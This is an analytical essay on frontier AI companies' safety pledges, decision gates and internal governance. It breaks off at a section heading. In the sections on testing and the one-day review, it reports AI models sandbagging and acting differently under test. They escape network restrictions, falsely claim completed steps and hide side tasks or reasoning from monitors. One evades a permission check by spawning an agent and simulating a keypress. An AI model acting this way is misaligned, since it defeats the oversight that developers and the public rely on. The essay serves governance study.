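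*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had met it. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A promise to stop has a weak basis if the company may notice the trigger late and has to judge it from forecasts that outsiders can't see.

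If the filing means that Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, half of the condition for using up its lead is met. The other half depends on whether a competitor will soon have one too, which Anthropic judges for itself. It said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic postponed its pretraining run, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called these steps voluntary and hoped "to formalize" them over time. Anthropic therefore paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. A company can evidently pause for a few weeks without having promised to, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to when it wants to resume.

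### Why the company let go

Anthropic's central reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

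It had also proved hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing such tests didn't establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But it couldn't use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act, which had been one of the policy's purposes.

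Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models became very dangerous, but federal policy had turned towards growth and competitiveness. Some of the highest safeguards may be impossible for one company anyway. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

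The old rules also gave the company an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued more generally that companies know too little in advance to choose binding commitments wisely.

That is a serious objection to all promises of this kind. But the reason to promise early is that the company will be less impartial later. If it can drop a promise whenever it learns something new, it can also drop one because keeping it has become expensive, and outsiders will struggle to tell which has happened. Competition was not new in 2026, and the original policy was meant to hold despite it.

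A promise can help a company finish its work on time even if the threat behind it is flawed. Anthropic says that while its promise lasted, the need to comply pushed it to develop filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the corresponding safeguards into force in May 2025.

### Honest, or broken?

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind, though they had never thought a pause likely. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer.

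They still count the change as a loss. A company that broke a public promise to pause would have faced an outcry, and one that kept it would have sent a costly signal that the danger was real. A report that concludes the risk is high but justifies going ahead will attract less attention than either would have. They also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has so far.

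Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but he wants Anthropic held to account for having promised it. He had set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would at some point force a pause, as Hubinger expected. After version 3.0, it stood at about 0%. thezvi thinks it better to admit defeat in advance than to break the rules quietly when the time comes, but concludes that Anthropic now makes only statements of intent. He adds that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it has made trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments.

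The most prominent attack came in November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It alleges, among other things, that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. Constantin (2026) observed in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers have little else in common. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

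The pledge was certainly weaker after February. "Quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic published a long explanation that day and keeps a public log of changes. It was less forthcoming in November, when Zinner could find no announcement outside the securities filing that it had met its research threshold. The statement is also evidence of how breaking a promise affects a company. Critics did some damage to Anthropic's reputation, nine months later and at the worst moment for its share sale, but the sale went ahead.

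### When everyone has an exception

Other developers have similar exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little unless everyone applies them, and Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

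OpenAI's exception is the narrowest of these, since it applies only after a rival has acted. Anthropic's October 2024 exception could apply when a rival was about to act. Under Google DeepMind's wording, it may be enough that others haven't signed up, even if nobody does anything reckless. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is closest to Google DeepMind's approach, although it gives much more detail on when the company would wait.

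Such exceptions can make companies' promises fail together. Suppose five companies each promise to hold back, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of breaking the promise for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If every promise has an exception for careless rivals, the first lapse can release all the other companies, whereas unconditional promises would still bind them. If the exceptions also cover what a rival is "about to" do, two companies can each treat the other's preparations as a reason to act before either has broken its promise, even though neither would have gone first.

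OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall but doesn't stop them from falling. If the most careless company cuts its safeguards, every company with such a rule may drop to just above the new level, and do so again after the next cut. Polborn's model of competing developers has nearly the same outcome, with every developer as lax as the most reckless one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a related cycle in March 2026, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments.

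Defenders of the exceptions reply that a company's restraint achieves little once a rival has created the danger. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If one model already helps anyone who asks to make a biological weapon, a second that does the same adds little risk. But if each poorly controlled model has an independent 10% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, a second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. A single exception covering both dangers is therefore too broad.

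Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own promises. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But the exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind date from 2025, so version 3.0 can't have caused them. Anthropic's broader 2024 exception came before both and may have served as a model.

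### How well have companies kept their word?

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report on their systems' limits. Nine more companies joined later. None of the commitments required anyone to stop. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The method can't distinguish a company that neglects security from one that keeps its measures secret, so the last figure probably overstates the neglect.

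The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. The signers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that existed against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. These scores cover only what companies wrote, and they show that many companies kept the promise to publish but left large gaps in their frameworks.

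The newest scores come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous winter, before it dropped the promise to pause, although the reviewers urged it to reverse that decision.

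The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises, and some of its criteria are open to dispute. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own controls. Still, the pattern across subjects fits the two earlier studies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned between B+ and B- for sharing information, but no better than D+ for their plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

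### Promising to publish

Companies seem to keep promises to publish more reliably than promises to stop. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026 and the second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August. It has also met some of its published safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. One was to build an internal system that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find ways around its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this system in October, almost three months early.

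Such promises are easy to keep, so even mild embarrassment is enough of a penalty for breaking them. They also have triggers that are easier to check. Anyone can see that a report is late, but only people with access to the models and the forecasts can tell whether a threshold has been passed.

Anthropic has several times made its policy easier to comply with, though there was an argument for each change. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) disclosed this lapse, along with a few others that it thought posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month its stricter safeguards took effect, it removed protection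 against sophisticated insiders from its security standard, reasoning that theft by a few employees hardly affected the relevant risks. In July 2026 it stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

California's act on frontier AI now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons, which gives companies an incentive to word their commitments cautiously. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for such laws and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

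The larger weakness is that a report doesn't stop anything. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the company's trust must approve the report too, but only if the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals being just as dangerous. For a model used inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. By then, engineers may have been using the model for weeks. The analysis would form part of a decision gate if engineers couldn't use the model until the analysis was finished and somebody with the power to refuse had accepted it.

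## What does a decision gate consist of?

A risk assessment can delay a model only if the company has settled what the assessment must contain, who can reject it, and what happens while a decision is pending. NASA and drug regulators answered similar questions long before AI companies faced them.

NASA divides a space project into phases, from early studies to the end of operations, with a "key decision point" before each one. A review board from outside the project first examines the design, the budget and the risks. A senior official named in advance can then let the project into the next phase, attach conditions, keep it in its current phase, or start the process of ending it. The official signs a memorandum recording the decision and what the project has agreed to deliver.

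Drug developers test a drug on more people in each phase. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people and is mainly for finding safe doses. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 on hundreds or thousands, normally against a placebo or an existing treatment. In the United States, an ethics board must approve each trial, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial at any time, and a company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

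### The parts of a gate

Every gate has a trigger, the event that closes it. A trigger is strong if others can see that it has happened, as with the first request for staff accounts, and weak if it depends on the opinion of the people it would hold up, such as their view that a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Nobody needs to measure the model's abilities to know that training has started. Anthropic's current rule on risk reports depends more on judgement, because Anthropic decides whether an internal model is risky enough to need one. But a report must also cover any model Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research,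 a condition that is easier to check.

The next part of a gate is the evidence it requires. A rule that requires only "appropriate testing" lets a company choose its tests once it can guess the results. A stronger rule fixes the tests and pass marks beforehand, as drug companies must name the main outcome of a phase 3 trial before they see the data. OpenAI sets some pass marks in advance for its automated tests of dangerous abilities. It also has testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a refusal can hide an ability. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, since it can't yet specify which tests will matter. This allows for evidence that nobody foresaw, but Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

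The people who built a model often know best how to test it, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. In a weak gate, they run the tests and send the decider a summary. In a strong one, people who don't report to the builders see the raw results, repeat some tests and add their own. OpenAI's internal advisory group may ask for independent opinions but doesn't have to.

A decider is strong if it can refuse a launch and nobody who wants the launch can overrule it, and weak if it can only give advice or is also responsible for meeting the launch date. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or an appointee of the chief executive decides.

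A gate's default determines what happens if evidence is missing or nobody reaches a decision. The FDA uses opposite defaults at different stages. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, though it still needs an ethics board's approval. But if the FDA misses its deadline for deciding whether to approve the drug for sale, the drug stays off the market.

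A strong gate allows enough time for the slowest important test and for reviewers to study the complete results. In a weak gate, managers fix the launch date first and give reviewers whatever time is left. A strong gate also gives reviewers a deadline, so that they can't block a project indefinitely by not answering. If they miss the deadline, they should have to explain why to the board, but the model should stay locked.

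A written record of the decision is more useful later if it lists the evidence, each reviewer's vote and reasons, and the problems the reviewers expect, rather than only the word "approved." Others can then compare those forecasts with what happens. OpenAI has committed to documenting its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

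Reviewers can also attach conditions to an approval. "Use with care" is a weak condition because people can disagree about whether someone has broken it. Software can enforce a condition such as "fifty named engineers, no internet access, until March 1".

Finally, a gate needs a way to reopen decisions. In a strong gate, certain events, such as an accident or further training, suspend an approval automatically, while in a weak one the approval lasts until somebody senior has doubts. OpenAI's framework calls for a new review after a major change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers retrain it, and OpenAI's board can reverse decisions. A team whose model fails also needs a way to try again, but only after changing the model or finding new evidence.

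### How many reviewers should have to agree?

Suppose five reviewers vote on a model. Each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly approving it if it is dangerous, and the same chance of mistakenly refusing it if it is safe.

| Approvals required | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
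| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If three approvals are enough, a dangerous model passes when three, four or five reviewers make a mistake. The chance of this is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%. If all five must approve, the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But a single mistaken refusal then blocks a safe model, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile when passing a dangerous model is more than 81 times as bad as wrongly refusing a safe one. Requiring all five instead of four is worthwhile only when passing a dangerous model is more than about 6,600 times as bad. A wrong refusal usually delays the team by a few weeks, since it can improve its evidence and return. Four approvals are therefore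 easy to justify for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Unanimity makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights.

These figures depend heavily on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose all five read the same test report, and for 5% of dangerous models a flaw in the report convinces everyone that the model is safe. Suppose the reviewers also make enough independent mistakes to keep each one's total error rate at 10%. A dangerous model then passes 5.1% of the time if three approvals are enough, and 5.0% of the time if all five must approve. Requiring unanimity therefore stops almost no additional dangerous models, though it still blocks many safe ones. The company would gain more from a second, independent set of tests than from a sixth reviewer.

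Repeated attempts also weaken a vote. If a team could submit the same dangerous model to ten new panels, each with independent reviewers and a three-vote rule, the chance that at least one panel would pass it would be more than 8%.

### How AI differs from drugs and spacecraft

An AI company can copy much of what NASA and drug developers do, including fixed decision points, outside reviewers and a small first group of users. But AI capabilities are much harder to measure than a drug's effect on blood pressure. A model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions it has, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do.

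A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Models can also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test. Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Drug trials have no equivalent problem, because a drug can't change its side effects in response to being tested.

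An AI model can also cause harm before its developer releases it, unlike a drug, which can't harm patients who haven't taken it, or an unlaunched spacecraft, which endangers few people except those working near it. Mythos Preview got round network restrictions and reached the internet in about 0.01% of its training episodes. In every case that Anthropic observed, the model used this access only to complete its task. A model with other aims, or one given a task that involved attacking something, could have done damage long before any review of its release.

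Timing is another difficulty, since a phase 3 trial can take years and a frontier model may have a successor within months. A drug approved by the FDA also has a fixed composition, whereas AI developers often keep training a model after testing an early version. An approval should therefore apply to a particular version of a model and the tools it can use.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

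OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra on August 7, 2026, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Acting without waiting for proof was a strong way to apply a trigger that is hard to measure.

What the trigger required is less clear. Besides its general demand for safeguards during development, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of models at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Forlini's description of a commitment to pause was therefore closer to the text than the general demand alone suggests. But OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt, and it may also have changed the rule before August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) described the framework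 as 29 pages long, while the 2025 version has 21 pages.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Each paused training run or test stayed stopped by default until it complied, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. OpenAI also added a gate on use by its own staff. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before the model became more widely available as a coding agent.

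OpenAI had evidence that Astra was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that material from this test had leaked into the training data, so it built another from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

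It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks, along with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI had also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors rely on.

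On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted the large training run it had paused. It released Astra on September 3, on the condition that only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first. But neither the August 7 nor the September 1 announcement names the people who made the decision or a test result that would have blocked the release. OpenAI had a sensible trigger and a firm default for individual jobs, but it was still working out the standard for passing after the model had reached the gate.

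### Anthropic's one-day review

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. It added another step for Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card, a public account of its tests and behaviour. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the first deployable version, and Anthropic kept it out of the internal tools that let a model run commands and edit files by itself.

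Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen quick sets of tests. They gave the model a week's worth of real coding requests from staff, checked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and tried to make it steal its own weights. It refused to steal them, and the team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals. But the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, and it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

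This was a real gate, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only after staff had started using the model under monitoring. Anthropic's monitors caught one early version evading a permission check by starting a second agent and writing a script that simulated a keypress to approve that agent's commands.

Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed so much. Testers had little time, which encouraged them to look for blatant failures, and their automated tools did not imitate very long tasks well. The few people with access also tried the model in fewer situations than the whole staff would have.

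Monitors found the worst behaviour, attempts to get round restrictions, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, and testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance. Anthropic still thought the day worthwhile and planned to repeat the review for later models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use. Its account of the review includes no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what would have made Anthropic keep the block in place.

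### Fourteen days without a decision

The waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November 2026 is fourteen times as long, but it is only a timer. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which applies for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". It bars only research aimed at making future models more capable, so the wait itself doesn't prevent staff from using the model for safety research or other work.

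It is also unclear when the 14 days begin. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still changing how it trained the model. If the 14 days begin only when training ends, researchers could use such versions to improve later models before then.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Amodei thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, presumably because the wait would apply to each new model. Häggström considers the promised wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon,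 and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car.

The 14-day wait gives testers more time than Anthropic's one-day review did but, unlike the review, doesn't require evidence. Anthropic could combine the two by testing the model during the wait and keeping it locked until somebody approves it. If the tests went well and the reviewers were prompt, this would take no longer than the wait does now.

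### A gate for internal deployment

A company could build such a gate as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and it could adjust them with experience.

1. When a training run produces a version that staff could use, including an early one, the computer system gives access only to a test team. A version can skip the full review only if a separate checking team agrees that it is no more capable than one that has already passed.
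2. Before testing begins, the company tells its staff which tests it will use, what the pass marks are and who the five reviewers will be. Nobody may lower a pass mark after seeing the results.
3. The test team works in a sandbox without internet access, and monitors watch everything the model does. The team collects at least 30,000 responses from realistic work, including tasks that last for hours, and also tests a version that hardly ever refuses.
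4. The checking team, which doesn't report to the model's builders, reads the raw results, repeats a tenth of the tests and runs others that the builders haven't seen.
5. The model stays locked for at least 14 days after the test team receives it. The reviewers get at least four days to study the complete reports from both teams, so a late report extends the lock.
6. Each reviewer writes an opinion before hearing the others, and four of the five must approve. If they haven't voted within a week of receiving the reports, they must explain the delay to the board, and the model stays locked.
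7. The first approval gives 50 named employees access for 30 days under monitoring. They may not use the model for capabilities research or let it change the code that trains its successor.
8. At the end of the 30 days, the reviewers study what the monitors found and vote on wider use, including capabilities research. Access ends if they don't approve an extension.
9. After each vote, the reviewers send the board a record of the evidence, votes, objections and conditions, and the problems they expect. Employees can read it, except for details that would help someone misuse the model.
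10. Anyone on the safety team can suspend access after a serious incident, and further training or a powerful new tool suspends it automatically. Only the reviewers can restore it. A team that fails the review may return only with a changed model or new evidence.

Steps 7 and 8 make early use another test, much like a small drug trial, because monitored use of Mythos Preview revealed problems that a day of testing had missed. They would also slow research, because researchers would have to wait at least 44 days before using a new model to improve its successors. That wait is about as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay, so it would set research back by a similar amount.

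The sandbox in step 3 has to work before any reviewer votes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so a company that tests a dangerous model carelessly can cause the harm the gate is supposed to prevent.

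## Who inside a company can stop a project?

Reviewers who refuse to unlock a model usually work for the company that wants to use it. Their refusal holds only if the people above them can't overrule or replace them, or call another vote. Banks faced this problem long before AI companies did, because a trader's risky bets can look like skill until they go wrong.

### Traders, checkers and auditors

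Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, its trader in Singapore, lost £827 million, more than the bank could pay. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide his losses in a little-used account.

Banks now usually separate these jobs into what they call the three lines of defence. Traders and lenders take risks and are responsible for controlling them. Risk and compliance staff advise them, check their controls and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board, not to the managers.

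*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed the same division for AI developers. Research and product leaders would manage the risks of the models they build. Risk, legal and compliance teams would help them and question their methods. Internal auditors would test whether this worked, for example by hiring people to attack a model that the other teams had approved, or looking for ways around a safety policy.

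Schuett thinks boards especially need internal auditors. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so they need an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. An outside auditor can't fully fill that role because it may lack context, the company may not want to show it sensitive research, and it sees the company only at intervals.

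In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, such as a survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinationals in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics of the model say that risk staff may work so closely with the risk-takers that they come to share their attitudes. Risk staff may also lack the expertise to challenge the risk-takers, or fail to realise that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them.

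### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight, which closely follow the banks' arrangement.

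| Layer in the accord | Its job | Nearest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | The traders' own controls |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Risk and compliance staff, with some of internal audit's work |
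| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | External auditor |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all the others and ensure that the company fixes problems | The board's risk or audit committee |

The accord assigns one internal team the work that a bank would split between risk staff and internal auditors. The team should be "empowered", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the reported terms don't require it to be independent of management. A company could apparently comply with a team that reports to its head of research. Some writers on banking count government supervisors as a further line of defence. The accord has no equivalent, since its last layer is part of the company's board.

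The agreement also has no penalties and no enforcer. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, and Trump called it "morally binding". The reported terms don't give anyone the power to block a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems. This duty could justify holding a model back, but the committee could also accept a promise to fix the problems after launch.

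The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, each company is to form its checking team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to convene its board committee. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish its work.

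People judge the accord largely by what they expect to follow it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its goal as already achieved.

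### Committees, councils and a trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to order safety measures, up to halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring, obtained a promise that the committee would remain part of the foundation. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

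The committee's power over training is less certain. The terms let it oversee how OpenAI develops models, but they only mention halting a release. A launch also goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, so it has a veto rather than a decision gate.

The committee's members need to know what is happening to use a veto in time. They can demand reports from executives, and their chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors. But in November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't show whether the committee took part in that decision.

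The committee is also less separate from the company than its place in the foundation suggests. At the time of the restructuring, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. One of them was Altman, the chief executive, so he had a say in who served on the committee that might have to overrule him. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board.

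Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Officer judges risk reports with the chief executive and approves relevant decisions on training and deployment, which should therefore wait for that approval. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints or can dismiss the officer. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A bank would try not to let someone who helps run the business also judge whether its risks are acceptable.

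The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that helps choose the board, normally receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. They also see the decision and the internal reviewers' criticisms. The board gets quarterly updates on staff reports that the company has broken its policy, and an employee can take a complaint about the officer to a director. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound. As a fairly easy improvement, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

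According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They can appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors, a share that was to grow to a majority. The trust can't halt a training run itself, but it could replace directors with others willing to dismiss a chief executive who refused to halt one. That might take weeks, and the run could finish first. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

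Google DeepMind comes closer to an automatic halt. Its September 2025 framework bars the general release of a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous ability until an internal governance body accepts a written argument that the model is safe. The rule also covers some large internal deployments, but not training. The bodies that can approve a model include councils of the company's own senior staff, and Google's parent, Alphabet, can overrule or replace them. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

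Meta's February 2025 framework left these decisions to senior managers and called for them to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe Meta couldn't prevent. The Future of Life Institute says Meta has since weakened or voided its pledge to pause. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so no committee at Meta could resist him for long.

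xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical pass marks for some tests and provided for a named member of staff to take charge of each major risk, but it didn't create an independent committee. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. The Emirati developer G42 did nearly the reverse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42's framework 90% for having a risk committee of managers, but 0% for naming the people responsible for each risk. G42's rules also require it to pause further development of a model's capabilities if it can't provide the necessary security. A company can therefore write a halt that covers training, although G42's committee consists entirely of its own officers.

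### Five days at OpenAI

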